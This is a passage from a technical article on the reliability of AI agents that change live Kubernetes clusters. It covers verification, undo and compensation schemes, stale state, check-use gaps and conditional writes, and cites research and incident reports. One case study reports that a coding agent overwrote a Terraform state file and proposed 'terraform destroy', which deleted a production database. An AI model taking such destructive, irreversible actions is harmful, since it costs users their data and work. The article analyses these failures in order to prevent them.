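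These results need some caution. The score measured whether the agent found the cause of an incident, so "verification" here mostly means checking a diagnosis, and only indirectly checking whether a change has taken effect. The link between incorrect verification and failure is also partly true by definition, because an agent that checks a wrong diagnosis and accepts it has failed. The article also lists incorrect verification among both the fatal errors and the recoverable ones.

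Its main advice is still sound. The software around the model should require outside evidence, such as a cleared alert or a changed state in the cluster, instead of letting the model alone decide when to stop. Soon after a change, the cluster's state is better evidence because alerts lag. For the nginx upgrade, the software could check the rollout and the page nginx serves, as recommended earlier, before it accepts a report of success.

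Such a rule must also let an agent stop without succeeding, or an agent with an impossible task will never end. *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (Cemri, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that does this. The agent checks its work against a list of failures typical of its system. If it finds a failure, it may try to repair it up to three times, after which it must report any remaining problems instead of claiming success. The researchers also argue that a fixed list such as MAST misses failures peculiar to one domain. For example, MAST has no entry for reading a status field before the controller has updated it. The lists the researchers generated for six domains had only about 14% of their entries in common.

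### Waiting too long

When a service is already down, waiting too long after each attempted repair prolongs the outage. Suppose an agent knows three plausible repairs, only the third of which works, and any effect would be visible within a minute. The outage lasts three minutes if the agent waits one minute after each attempt, but 21 minutes if it waits ten minutes before giving up on each failed repair. In the waiting-time experiment described earlier, the agent's prompt included the advice that a long wait is better than failing, which is reasonable for a planned upgrade but poor advice for an outage.

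Repeated checks are useful in this situation. Sebin and colleagues found repeated steps in over 90% of Kimi K2's successful runs. They attribute this partly to the work itself, since an engineer may read the same figure several times to see whether a service is recovering. Gemini 3 Flash repeated steps less often in its failed runs, and may sometimes have failed because it did not check often enough.

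How long an agent should wait before its next step depends on what that step could destroy. During an outage, it can try a second repair soon after the first if it can reverse the first. Before it deletes a disk, it should wait for proof that nobody needs the data, even if this takes an hour.

### Resuming interrupted work

A checkpoint is a saved record of a task's progress. For an upgrade, it might contain the old and new versions, the steps completed and the result of each. After a crash, a new agent reads the record and continues from there.

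Restoring a checkpoint returns the agent to what it knew earlier but doesn't undo changes to the cluster. *DART* (2026) examines cases where recovery must preserve work done by later steps, and concludes that saved state is necessary but not sufficient for sound recovery. Suppose an agent creates a database, moves customers to it and then discovers an error in how it created the database. If it returns to the checkpoint before the creation and starts again, the customers lose what they have saved since. The system therefore needs a rule for which checkpoints the agent may still return to.

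Durable execution automates the record-keeping. The software that runs a task logs every step, and after a crash it reruns the task but skips the logged steps. *Reliable Actors with Retry Orchestration* (Tardieu, Grove and colleagues, 2021) describes a system for ordinary cloud programs that is guaranteed to retry failed calls and never repeat completed ones. For an agent, the log must also include the model's decisions, because the model might choose a different step when the task is rerun.

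One gap remains. The process can crash after a change has taken effect but before the log records it, and the log then shows a step that may or may not have happened. Jarmak describes how to handle this:

1. Before the change, the agent's software saves what it is about to do, together with an identifier.
2. It sends the request with that identifier.
3. It records the result.
4. If it crashes between steps 2 and 3, its replacement finds an intention without a result and sends the request again with the same identifier.

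The receiving system must then either return the earlier result or end up in the same state. `kubectl set image` does the second. If a system does neither, somebody has to find out what happened and fix it.

Sometimes the agent should reverse what it has done instead of continuing. A compensating action cancels the effect of an earlier one, as a cancellation does for a flight booking. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) builds this into the software around an agent. The software logs every tool call and stores which tool reverses which. When a call fails, it tries again if the fault looks temporary, then looks for another tool that could do the job, and finally reverses the completed steps, starting with the latest. The order matters because later steps may depend on earlier ones. An agent that has created a disk, started a database on it and directed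 traffic there has to redirect the traffic first and delete the disk last.

On difficult planning tasks, this was at least 1.5 times as fast as leaving recovery to a language model, and it cut token use by a similar factor. But if the software finds no compensating action for a tool, it assumes that the tool has no side effects, which Perera and colleagues call a simplification. On a cluster, that assumption would be dangerous because the most destructive actions are among those with no compensating action. A safer default is to stop and ask a person.

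### Undo and retry in STRATUS

*STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) combines undoing repairs with testing whether they have helped. The system uses four agents to detect a fault in a cluster, diagnose it, repair it and, if necessary, undo the repair. Its safety condition, transactional no-regression, requires that no repair leave the cluster in a worse state than when the system detected the fault.

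To apply the condition, the system needs a number for how bad things are. Chen and colleagues define the severity of a state s as

μ(s) = w₁ × alerts + w₂ × broken service guarantees + w₃ × unhealthy machines

where the weights w are positive, and a complete outage has infinite severity. A repair then proceeds as follows:

1. The agent records the current state and its severity.
2. It carries out a plan of at most 20 commands.
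3. It measures the severity again.
4. If the severity is no higher than before, the changes stay. Otherwise the undo agent reverses them, beginning with the latest, and the repair agent can try another plan.

In one of the researchers' examples, the agent stops a program, patches it and starts three new pods. The severity rises from 15 to 22 while the program is off, then falls to 11, so the change stays. With a faulty image, the severity rises from 15 to 24 and then to 30, and undoing the change brings it back to 15.

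The proof that this works is by induction. Let b be the severity when the system detects the fault. A plan that stays in place ends with a severity no higher than when it began, and a plan that the system undoes ends with the same severity as when it began. The severity is therefore at most b after any number of plans. The proof assumes that only one agent at a time changes the cluster, that undoing a plan restores the earlier state exactly, and that every plan has a limited length.

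The researchers tested the system with GPT-4o on 13 repair problems from AIOpsLab, another set of simulated incidents. They also removed parts of the method to see how much each contributed.

| Version | Problems solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 9 of 13 | 812 s |
| One attempt only | 2 of 13 | 73 s |
| Retries without undo | 3 of 13 | 1,222 s |

Retrying helped little unless the system first removed the effects of the failed attempt. Chen and colleagues say this is because each failed repair leaves the cluster harder to fix. The best competing agent solved six problems. Thirteen problems is a small sample, but the difference between solving nine and solving three is large enough to take seriously.

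On ITBench, the system solved half of the 18 problems, compared with 9% for the benchmark's own agent. In eight problems, the simulated fault disappeared when a pod restarted, so the system could solve them by restarting pods one by one. Much of this success would not carry over to real clusters, because a restart would not fix a wrong setting or a broken machine.

The condition also guarantees less than its name suggests. It applies only between plans, so users are still affected by the rise from 15 to 22. A change that achieves nothing also meets the condition, because the severity only has to be no higher than before. The lock stops the system's own agents from working at the same time, but a colleague or a controller may still change the cluster during a plan. Undoing the plan could then overwrite the colleague's work.

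The condition's largest gap for slow operations is that it sets no waiting time before the second measurement. If the agent measures while new pods are still starting, the severity may be higher than before, and the system then undoes a good repair. If an alert appears only after five minutes of errors, a harmful change can pass a measurement taken after one minute. Undoing a change is also slow, so an agent that begins its next plan immediately starts from a mixture of old and new state.

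The system reduces these risks by declaring a fault repaired only when the alert has cleared, user requests succeed, and the pods and disks are healthy.

### Actions that nobody can undo

Sah and colleagues divide actions into reversible ones, ones that a second action can compensate for, and irreversible ones. On a cluster, even an action that looks reversible can leave something behind.

| Action | What an agent can restore | What stays lost or changed |
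|---|---|---|
| Change an image or the number of pods | The earlier setting | Requests that failed in the meantime |
| Restart a pod | A working pod | Unsaved data in its memory |
| Charge a customer twice | The money, through a refund | The customer's extra trouble |
| Delete a column from a database | The empty column | Its contents, unless there is a backup |
| Delete a disk without a backup | Nothing | All the data |
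| Send a message or reveal a password | Nothing, though a new password limits the harm | What the recipients have learned |

STRATUS refuses actions that it can't undo, or replaces them with ones it can. For instance, it moves a file to a backup disk instead of deleting it. Chen and colleagues admit that their rules may not catch every destructive command and that undoing actions perfectly remains difficult, especially for data inside applications and effects outside the cluster.

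The same substitution would have saved the database at the start of this section. The agent could have stopped the old copy once the new one had all the data, kept the old disk for a few days, and left deleting the disk to a separate task with its own check.

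## How an agent's picture of the cluster goes out of date

An agent that waits for every rollout and counts its repairs correctly can still do damage if it acts on a wrong idea of what the cluster contains. That wrong idea can come from four sources.

| Source | Example | Does reading again help? |
|---|---|---|
| An old tool result in the agent's context | The agent listed the pods at 9:00 and relies on that list at 9:20 | Yes |
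| A lagging copy | The agent reads now, but the program that answers has not yet received the latest changes | Only once the copy has caught up |
| A change by another person or program | A colleague moves nginx to 1.17.0 just after the agent has read 1.14.2 | Yes, until the next change |
| A wrong record of what exists | An inventory of the company's systems leaves out the production database | No, if the agent reads the same inventory |

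The sources of stale state often combine. When an old tool result is wrong, the reason is usually that a colleague has changed something since. A wrong record is stale only in a loose sense, because it may never have been right. The agent can't correct it by waiting or rereading it, and has to compare it with the systems it describes.

### The check-use gap

The check-use gap is the time between checking a condition and acting on it, during which the condition can change. Security researchers call this problem "time of check to time of use" (TOCTOU). In the classic case, a program checks that a file is safe, and an attacker swaps the file before the program opens it.

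In an ordinary program, the gap between a check and the action that depends on it is often a tiny fraction of a second. An agent's gap is longer because the model has to read the result, think about it and write the next call. Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, measured the difference with GPT-4o in a simulated office chat system. The gap between two dependent tool calls averaged 1.70 seconds when the model made them one after the other, and 0.07 seconds when software ran both as one. The model's processing therefore accounted for about 96% of the gap. The gap may grow to half a minute if the model reasons at length, or half an hour if a person has to approve the command.

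The risk grows with the gap. If other people and programs change an object at random moments, on average once every m seconds, the chance of at least one change during a gap of g seconds is

P = 1 − e^(−g/m)

For an object that changes every ten minutes on average (m = 600), this gives:

| What happens between check and action | Gap | Chance of a change |
|---|---|---|
| Software runs both calls | 0.07 s | 0.01% |
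| A fast model writes the second call | 1.7 s | 0.3% |
| A model reasons at length | 30 s | 5% |
| The agent does other work first | 5 min | 39% |
| A person approves the command | 30 min | 95% |

Many of these changes are harmless, such as a new label on a pod. But changes don't come at random moments. During an outage, when an agent is most likely to be at work, several engineers and controllers may be trying to repair the same program, so the formula understates the risk.

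Careful reasoning on a live cluster therefore leaves the agent with older information, because the cluster can change while the model thinks. The agent can avoid most of this aging by reasoning first and then repeating the important reads just before it acts. At least one model call still separates the last read from the change, unless the system itself tests the condition as it applies the change. The next section covers such tests.

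### How common the gap is in agents' plans

Lilienthal and Hong also built TOCTOU-Bench, a set of tasks for studying this gap. They started with the 97 tasks in AgentDojo, an existing test of agent security, and removed those that concern a different kind of attack or need only one tool call. The remaining 66 tasks cover banking, office chat, travel booking, and email and calendar work, and none involves a cluster.

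The researchers checked the correct sequence of tool calls for each task by hand. They marked a task as vulnerable if one call reads something and a later call assumes it has not changed, as when an agent finds a free hour in a calendar and then books it. By this test, 56 of the 66 tasks were vulnerable.

Most cluster repairs have the same form, so the share would probably be high there too. But the figure counts only opportunities for error. The evaluation covered the agents' plans and the length of the gaps, and nobody changed a calendar or an account during a gap to see what the agent would do.

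They tried three defences:

- **Rewriting the request.** A language model rephrased each user's request to discourage plans that check first and act later. The number of vulnerable plans fell from 55 to 53. The requests were so specific that they left little choice of plan, and the researchers expect a larger effect on open-ended tasks.
- **Monitoring the calls.** GPT-4o looked at every ordered pair of tools and labelled the risky pairs. A monitor then watched for those pairs, and could halt the call and alert the user. It caught 25% of the vulnerable cases in the reference sequences but only 14% in the plans the agent actually made, because the tool descriptions alone don't reveal what the user wants.
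- **Fusing tools.** The software merged a risky pair into one tool, which shortened the gap from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds as described above.

With all three in place, the share of executed runs that contained a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%, or from about eight tasks to five. The starting 12% seems far too low if 55 of 66 plans were vulnerable. It probably counts only the cases the monitor detected, since 14% of 55 is about eight. If so, most vulnerable runs went unnoticed before and after.

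Fusing looks like the most useful of the three for a cluster. It shortens the gap to 0.07 seconds, but another program can still make a change in that time. The model also can't look at the first result before the second call runs, so the fused tool needs a fixed rule for when to stop. If the monitor halts a call to ask the user, the gap grows by however long the user takes to answer.

### Agents that do not notice time passing

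Without a timestamp, a tool result such as "8 pods running" looks the same in a model's context whether the agent read it three seconds or three hours ago. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (Cheng, Soltani Moakhar et al., 2025) tests whether models repeat a tool call at the right times.

The TicToc data set covers 76 scenarios in which information changes slowly, such as baggage rules, at a medium pace, such as hotel prices, or fast, such as share prices. In one scenario, which is close to cluster work, an agent distributes processes among servers according to their current load. Each conversation ends with a question that the agent could answer from an earlier tool result. Each of the 1,864 conversations has three versions, which differ only in the time before that last question. In the fast scenarios, the pause is typically three seconds, three minutes or three hours. In the slow ones,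 it is three minutes, three days or three months.

At least five people judged each version and chose between answering directly and calling the tool again. The researchers dropped the versions on which opinion was unclear and kept 3,016. They scored each model by its normalized alignment rate:

Rate = ½ × (share of calls made when people wanted one + share of calls avoided when people did not)

A model that always calls the tool scores ½ × (100% + 0%) = 50%, and so does a model that never calls it or guesses at random.

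Without timestamps, the best of 18 models scored just over 55%. The test's design almost guarantees this result, because the three versions of a conversation look identical to a model that has no timestamps, and a person without a clock couldn't tell them apart either.

With timestamps, no score exceeded 65%. OpenAI's models and some of the larger Qwen3 models improved noticeably, but most models called the tool more often in both groups, including the cases where people thought a new call was pointless. They also called it more often in longer conversations. Cheng and colleagues suggest that models treat the number of messages as a sign of how old their information is. On a cluster, that habit would mislead an agent that issues one command and sleeps for an hour, because the conversation would still be very short.

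The models mostly ignored information about elapsed time. When the researchers stated it outright, as in "2 minutes passed", most models did no better and the rest gained at most four percentage points, so difficulty with subtraction does not explain the low scores. In their written reasoning, the Qwen3 models mentioned timestamps in fewer than 4% of cases and used words about time in at most 16%. Some models also failed to follow their own reasoning. In a quarter of all cases, the 1.7-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 decided to answer directly and then called the tool anyway. Larger versions rarely did this.

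The researchers tried three fixes. A general reminder in the prompt to be aware of elapsed time had little or no effect. A longer prompt with worked examples helped OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini substantially, but few other models. Training worked best. The researchers trained five small models on 50 of the scenarios, and all five improved greatly on the other 26, which included the server-load scenario.

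These models are old by now. The AgentTime study described earlier suggests that current models can read a clock, but it did not test whether they check the cluster again at the right moment.

TicToc's score also treats both kinds of error as equally bad, which is wrong for a cluster. An unnecessary read uses a few extra tokens, whereas relying on an outdated one can lead an agent to delete the wrong pod. An agent that always reads again before making a change would score poorly in TicToc but be safer on a cluster.

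Developers can instead let ordinary code decide whether a result is too old to act on. In *ChronoState* (Siavoshian, Ramadan and colleagues, 2026), a small model learned to choose the right action from a stated rule and an elapsed time, for example when checking whether stored data had expired. With timestamps in the prompt and some extra training, it was right 99% of the time. *ChronoState* still recommends plain code for simple expiry checks because it is more transparent and reliable. For an agent on a cluster, such code could mark every tool result older than 30 seconds as expired and refuse any change based on it.

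### Old copies inside the cluster

An agent can read the cluster's state again and still get an old answer. Kubernetes stores its records in etcd, but each API server answers most requests from a copy in memory, and most controllers keep their own copy of the objects they watch. Changes pass from etcd to the API server and then to the controllers, and each copy can lag behind the one before it.

Before version 1.31, a program could get a quick but possibly old answer from the API server's in-memory copy, or have the API server read the latest state from etcd, which put a heavy load on the data store. The API server can now guarantee the latest data from its own memory, according to Kubernetes (2025). An ordinary `kubectl get` requests the latest data, so an agent that uses kubectl rarely has to worry about this copy. But if a tool server keeps its own copy of the cluster, the agent can't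 tell from an answer how old the data is.

Kubernetes has also changed how an API server handles waiting requests while it restarts and refills its memory. The server used to pass them on to etcd, which could overload etcd. In version 1.37, released in August 2026, it rejects some of them with the error "429 Too Many Requests" (Kubernetes, 2026). The agent should wait for the time given in the reply and then try again. It should not fall back on an old list or conclude that the cluster is down.

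The controllers' copies of the cluster's state cause more trouble. According to the Kubernetes design document *KEP-5647* (2025), a change may take anywhere from milliseconds to minutes to reach a controller, and operators have had no way to see the delay. One controller checks whether a machine is alive by looking for a regularly renewed record. If its copy of that record is old, it may mistake a healthy machine for a dead one.

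The strongest evidence of harm comes from *Automatic Reliability Testing for Cluster Management Controllers* (Sun, Luo and colleagues, 2022), which presents Sieve, a tool that runs a controller once normally and once with a disturbed view of the cluster, then compares the results. Sieve can crash the controller, delay its updates or change its connection so that it sees a past state. It found 46 new bugs in ten popular controllers, with consequences including outages, data loss and security holes. According to a table in Sun's slides (2022), stale state caused 19 of the 46 bugs, more than any other cause, and nine of the ten controllers had at least one such bug.

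Restarting a controller is especially risky because it may reconnect to an API server with an older copy of the cluster's state. Suppose a user deletes a test database and then creates a new one with the same name. The controller restarts and connects to a different API server, whose copy is ten minutes old and still shows the first database being deleted. The controller repeats the deletion and removes the new database's disk.

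Developers had fixed 22 of the 46 bugs by the time the study appeared. In April 2026, Kubernetes 1.36 added a more general protection to four built-in controllers, those for ReplicaSets, StatefulSets, DaemonSets and Jobs. Every write to the cluster receives a version number, and the controller records the number of its own last write. Before it acts again, it checks whether its copy of the cluster's state has reached that number, and if not, it skips the turn and tries later (Kubernetes, 2026).

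Say a controller needs ten pods and its copy of the cluster state shows eight. It creates two, and the second write is numbered 502. If its copy is still at 498, that copy still shows eight pods, and the controller could create two more, the same error made by the agent that repaired one shortage three times. The check prevents this by making the controller wait until its copy reaches 502.

This check keeps a controller from missing its own writes, but not writes made by others. If a colleague lowers the number of pods to six in write 503, a controller whose copy only goes up to write 502 still passes the check and acts on the old number. The design document leaves the restart problem for later work. Developers who write controllers for particular applications also have to adopt the protection themselves.

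An agent can have current information and still get an unexpected result, because the controller that carries out its request works from an older copy of the cluster's state. The `observedGeneration` field shows whether the controller has observed the agent's change to an object, but no similar field shows whether the controller's view of everything else is current.

### An outdated plan at AWS

In October 2025, a check-use gap took down a large part of the internet's infrastructure, with no language model involved. DynamoDB is a database service from AWS, Amazon's cloud business, and many other AWS services depend on it. Programs find it through DNS, which translates a name into the network addresses of machines. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes in detail how DynamoDB's addresses disappeared from DNS.

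One program, the DNS Planner, regularly writes a new plan that assigns machines to each of the service's names. Three copies of another program, the DNS Enactor, independently apply the plans from different locations. Before applying a plan, an Enactor checks once that the plan is newer than the one in force. It then updates the names one by one, which is normally quick.

On the night of October 19, one Enactor was unusually slow because it had to retry several names. The table uses invented plan numbers to show what happened next.

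| Step | Slow Enactor | Fast Enactor | Plan in force for the main name |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Checks that plan 100 is newer than plan 99, and starts | | 99 |
| 2 | Keeps retrying other names | Applies plan 140 to every name | 140 |
| 3 | Reaches the main name and applies plan 100 | Starts to clean up very old plans | 100 |
| 4 | | Deletes plan 100 | None |

Without the plan, the main name no longer pointed to any machine, and no Enactor could apply another plan. The automation therefore could not repair its own error.

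The slow Enactor's check was correct when it ran, but its result was out of date by step 3, and nothing made the Enactor repeat the check. Each update was a transaction, which kept two Enactors from mixing their plans under one name but did not stop an old plan from replacing a new one. The clean-up deleted plans much older than the one just applied, on the assumption, also outdated, that none of them was in use.

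The automation ran both steps without human approval, as designed. The fault began at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time. Engineers had traced it to DNS by 12:38 a.m. and restored the addresses by 2:25 a.m. Customers' computers had stored the empty DNS answer until it expired, so some could not connect until 2:40 a.m. An engineer or agent testing from one of those computers at 2:30 a.m. could have concluded that the repair had failed.

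Other AWS services took much longer to recover, and the whole disruption lasted about fourteen and a half hours. Part of the delay occurred because another system put new machines into service before their network settings had reached them. Health checks then failed on machines that were otherwise fine, and the system repeatedly removed them and brought them back.

AWS switched off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it had fixed the fault. The error was purely one of timing, since every program followed its instructions and the same steps in the usual order would have done no harm. The Enactor caused harm only because it was unusually delayed, but an agent that waits for a person's approval is routinely delayed by many minutes.

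### The loss of the DataTalks.Club database

The second case involves a language model, and time played a smaller part in it. On February 26, 2026, Alexey Grigorev, who runs the online course community DataTalks.Club, lost its production database while working with Claude Code. The sequence below combines Grigorev's own post, by alexeyondata, in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, with a later interview, Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*

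Grigorev manages cloud systems with Terraform, a program that creates and deletes them according to a written description. Terraform lists what it has created in a state file. `terraform apply` compares the description with that list and creates whatever is missing. `terraform destroy` deletes everything on the list. If the file is missing, Terraform runs as if nothing exists.

| Step | Who decided | Timing fault? |
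|---|---|---|
| A new website shares the Terraform project of the course platform, to save $5 to $10 a month | Grigorev, against Claude's advice | No |
| On a new laptop, Terraform finds no state file and plans about a hundred new resources instead of five or six | Nobody; Grigorev thought the file was in shared storage, but it was on the old computer | No, a wrong record |
| The agent starts to create them while Grigorev is still reading the plan | Grigorev, in advance, by letting the agent run commands without asking | Yes |
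| Grigorev stops it, and the agent begins to delete the duplicates one by one | Grigorev, with the instruction to leave production alone | No |
| Grigorev gives the agent an archive with the old state file before the clean-up is over | Grigorev, who thought it had finished | Yes, a premature action |
| The agent unpacks the archive over the current state file | The agent; Grigorev did not notice | It made Grigorev's picture stale |
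| The agent runs `terraform destroy` | The agent proposed it, and Grigorev accepted | Partly |

In the post, Grigorev found the proposal logical and did not stop the agent, but in the interview he recalls agreeing with it. He believed that the state file listed only the duplicates, which had been true until the agent unpacked the archive. The file now listed the production systems, and the command deleted them, along with the database holding two and a half years of students' work and its automatic backups.

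Fortune (2026) traced the loss to a small set-up mistake on the new laptop, but that explains only half of what happened. Without the state file, Terraform had an empty record of the existing systems, so it created unwanted copies. It could not have deleted the database using that empty record. The deletion required the old state file, which accurately listed the production systems, and Grigorev was mistaken about what that file contained.

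Better timing might still have prevented the loss. If Grigorev had confirmed that the clean-up was over before handing over the archive, as he says he should have, there would have been no reason to run `destroy` afterwards. Running `terraform plan -destroy` immediately before the command would also have helped, because it lists what Terraform would delete, and the database would have been on that list. The agent had less excuse than Grigorev for missing the change, because it had unpacked the archive itself and the step was in its record.

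The loss was so large because one Terraform project covered both the old platform and the new site, the database had no deletion protection, and deleting it also removed its backups. Timing did not affect the size of the loss. AWS found a hidden copy and restored the database about 24 hours later. The answers table alone had 1,943,200 rows.

After the incident, Grigorev moved the state file to shared storage, so a new laptop can't start from an empty list. He also stopped letting agents execute Terraform commands and began reviewing every plan himself, though a plan can still go out of date during the review. The database now has deletion protection, and a nightly job copies the data to separate storage that `terraform destroy` does not touch. These two measures limit the damage even when both the agent and the person have the wrong picture of the infrastructure.

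## Rechecking conditions at the moment of a change

An agent that has spent 30 seconds reasoning can read the cluster again before it acts, to catch anything that changed in the meantime. For an object that changes every ten minutes on average, the formula in the previous section gives a 5% risk of acting on old state without the second read. If the model reads again and then generates the command, the gap between the read and the write shrinks to about 1.7 seconds and the risk to 0.3%. If ordinary software makes both calls, the risk is about 0.01%. It never reaches zero, because the read and the write are separate requests and the system can accept somebody else's request between them.

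Other precautions also leave a gap between the check and the change. In a dry run, the API server works out a change and returns the result without storing it, but the real request comes later. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that checks each tool call against rules and current data while the model is still writing the call. The agents never broke the rules in the tests, but on a live system the data could still change before the call takes effect.

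To close the gap, the system that stores the data has to test the condition as it applies the change. This is a commit guard. Locks and transactions are two other ways to protect the interval between a read and a write. Suppose an agent has read that a program runs nginx 1.14.2 and wants to move it to 1.16.1:

| Method | How it works | If a colleague adds a label | If a colleague moves the program to 1.17.0 |
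|---|---|---|---|
| Version check | The request includes the version number of the record the agent read | The system refuses the change | The system refuses the change |
| Condition on the facts | The request applies only if the image is still 1.14.2 | The change goes through | The system refuses the change |
| Lock | The agent reserves the record before reading it | The colleague has to wait | The colleague has to wait |
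| Transaction | The system treats the read, the check and the write as one unit | The system may rerun the unit, and the change goes through | The system reruns the unit, which stops at the check |

### Which Kubernetes requests carry a condition

Every Kubernetes object has a resourceVersion, a string that changes whenever anybody modifies the object. A client can send this string back with a change, and the API server then refuses the change if the object has a newer version. Whether a client has to do so depends on the type of request, according to the documentation from Kubernetes:

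| Request | Condition | If the object has changed |
|---|---|---|
| PUT, which replaces the whole object | The client must send the resourceVersion it read | The server returns the error "409 Conflict" |
| Merge patch, which changes some fields | None, unless the client adds a resourceVersion | The patch goes through |
| JSON Patch, a list of steps | None, unless the client adds a resourceVersion or a "test" step | The patch goes through unless a condition fails |
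| Server-side apply, which submits the wanted fields | The server tracks which client manages each field | The server reports a conflict over a field, which the client can override |

The documentation sorts these rules by request, not by kubectl command, so the protection depends on what each command sends. `kubectl set image` sends a patch without a version. So does `kubectl apply` in its ordinary form, unless the file itself contains a resourceVersion. This is why the agent in an earlier example could take a colleague's 1.17.0 back down to 1.16.1 without an error. `kubectl scale` sends no condition by default, but it has an option for one:

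`kubectl scale deployment/web --current-replicas=8 --replicas=10`

This command fails if a colleague has meanwhile raised the requested number from 8 to 15. For other commands, a developer can add `-v=8` to print the request and see whether it contains a condition.

For the nginx upgrade, an agent can send a JSON Patch that tests the old image before replacing it:

```
kubectl patch deployment nginx-deployment --type=json -p='[
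  {"op": "test",
   "path": "/spec/template/spec/containers/0/image",
   "value": "nginx:1.14.2"},
  {"op": "replace",
   "path": "/spec/template/spec/containers/0/image",
   "value": "nginx:1.16.1"}]'
```

If the image is no longer 1.14.2, the test fails and the server changes nothing.

A resourceVersion check is stricter than this, and often too strict. During a rollout, the Deployment controller keeps updating the pod counts in the object's status, and each update changes the resourceVersion. An agent that reads the Deployment and sends a PUT three seconds later can get a conflict even though the requested state hasn't changed.

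Both kinds of condition can check only one object. Kubernetes has no transaction for a group of objects, and when kubectl changes several, it sends separate requests. An agent that deletes a configuration file because no program uses it cannot make the deletion conditional on the file still being unused, because that information is in other objects.

### Sixteen operations, with harmful and harmless changes

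*Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) compares such guards on identical tasks. Its test system, ShiftGuard, covers sixteen operations on jobs, data pipelines, storage and access rights, such as restarting a failed job, deleting an unused file or granting an approved role. The researchers listed what must be true for each operation to be safe: the object is in the right starting state, the policy allows the operation, the data is intact, and nobody has already carried out the operation. They then paired harmful changes, which make one of these conditions false, with harmless changes, which leave them all true.

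One operation promotes a snapshot, a saved copy of a data set, so that other programs start using it. The agent reads version 17 of the snapshot's record, which says that the snapshot has passed validation, that nobody has promoted it yet and that the policy allows promotion. Before the agent writes, one of three things happens:

| Change before the write | Global counter | Version check | Condition on the facts |
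|---|---|---|---|
| The snapshot fails validation, and its version becomes 18 | Blocks | Blocks | Blocks |
| An audit updates a field that promotion does not depend on, and the version becomes 18 | Blocks | Blocks | Allows |
| A monitoring program writes a note elsewhere, and the version stays at 17 | Blocks | Allows | Allows |

The global counter is a single number that rises with every change in the system. Only the failed validation makes the promotion unsafe, and the condition on the facts is the only guard that blocks the promotion for that change and no other.

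The researchers built the same operations in PostgreSQL, a widely used database. In simplified form, the promotion with a condition on the facts is a single command:

```
UPDATE snapshots SET promoted = true
WHERE id = 'snapshot-1'
  AND validation = 'PASSED' AND promoted = false
  AND policy = 'ALLOWED' AND integrity = 'OK'
```

The database tests the conditions and changes the row in one step. If no row matches, it changes nothing. The version check uses `version = 17` in place of the conditions on the facts.

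### Results of the forced races

In the main test, a second program made its change between the check and the action that relied on it. Each guard was tested on 3,520 scripted attempts, of which 1,600 included a harmful change, 1,600 a harmless one and 320 no change.

| Method | Unsafe writes, share of all attempts | Harmless changes that led to a block | Safe completion, share of all attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
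| No guard | 45.5% | 0% | 54.5% |
| Read again, then write | 45.5% | 0% | 54.5% |
| Global counter | 0% | 100% | 29.0% |
| Version check | 0% | 80% | 38.1% |
| Condition on the facts | 0% | 0% | 74.4% |
| Transaction with reruns | 0% | 0% | 74.4% |
| Short lock | 0% | 0% | 89.8% |

Two of these figures follow directly from the experiment's design. Without a guard, every harmful change led to an unsafe write, so the unsafe write rate was 45.5% (1,600 of 3,520 cases). The version check blocked 80% of the harmless cases because four in five harmless changes raised the version number. On a real cluster, both rates would depend on who else is making changes and what they change.

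Zheng and colleagues count an attempt as safely completed if the final state is valid, even when the other program produced that state and the guard blocked the agent. Their detailed results also allow a stricter count that includes only the agent's own safe writes. By that count, the condition on the facts completed 54.5% of attempts, the version check 18.2% and the global counter 9.1%. The 54.5% were all the attempts that did not meet a harmful change, so the condition on the facts lost no useful work.

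The lock, by contrast, scored high because the other program could not make its change while the agent's software held the lock. The agent's write therefore went first, while the facts were still true, and the other program had to try again afterwards. The software took the lock only after the agent had decided what to do, and held it for milliseconds or, at most, a fraction of a second. A later test shows that a lock is much more disruptive when an agent holds it while reasoning.

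All the guards took negligible time compared with the seconds a model needs for one reply. The condition on the facts typically took 0.19 milliseconds, the transaction 0.68 and the lock 0.52.

### What happens without forced timing

Rereading the state just before writing did not help in the forced races, because the other program always made its change after the second read. In further trials, up to sixteen other programs each made 20 changes a second at random moments, and the agents paused for up to 0.3 seconds between reading and writing. In the worst setting, unguarded writes were unsafe in 66% of attempts. When software reread the state just before the write, at most about 0.2% of attempts in any setting were unsafe.

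A second read gives most of the protection of a conditional write if software performs it and the write follows without delay. It is a sensible fallback for a tool that accepts no conditions. When the system does accept them, there is little reason to rely on a second read, since a conditional write takes no more effort and prevents all of these races.

In the timed runs, version checks also needlessly blocked many attempts on data that changed often. As the share of harmless changes rose from 10% to 70%, these needless blocks rose from 5% to 46% of all attempts. At 70%, agents safely completed 78% of attempts with a condition on the facts and 34% with a version check.

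### Who supplies the version number

A version check works only if the version number in the request is the one the agent read. Zheng and colleagues tested this with 3,456 proposed actions from three small open models, Qwen3-4B, Phi-4-mini and Gemma4-8B. They saved each proposal and replayed it under every guard, so they compared all the guards on the same decisions.

When the software recorded the version number at the read and attached it to the write, no unsafe write got through. When the model supplied the number, 4.9% of decisions ended in an unsafe write. All of these came from Phi-4-mini, which gave a wrong version in 44% of its proposals and caused unsafe writes in 14.7%. In the snapshot example, the model reads version 17 but writes 18 in its request, perhaps adding one for its own change. If the snapshot then fails validation and moves to version 18, the numbers match and the database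 promotes a bad snapshot.

In separate runs, Llama-3.2-3B often made the same error, while the larger Gemma4-31B and Qwen3.5-27B caused unsafe writes in about 1% of decisions or fewer. The leading models of late 2026 would presumably copy a number even more reliably. But nobody needs to depend on this, because the fix is simple. A Kubernetes tool server can store the resourceVersion from each read and add it to the next write without involving the model.

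The models' confidence ratings could not replace a guard because they hardly distinguished safe actions from unsafe ones, and 87% of proposals were in the highest confidence band. A model's rating cannot reflect changes that happened after its last read.

### Conditions that nobody wrote down

A condition on the facts protects only against the problems its author thought of. Removing the policy condition from the guard made 8.0% of the replayed decisions unsafe. Removing the condition on the starting state made 6.4% unsafe, and removing the test for an effect already in place made 4.0% unsafe. A policy condition that read an old cached copy of the policy was as bad as none, because it let through every action whose permission had just been withdrawn.

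The researchers also prepared five hazards that the complete guard did not cover:

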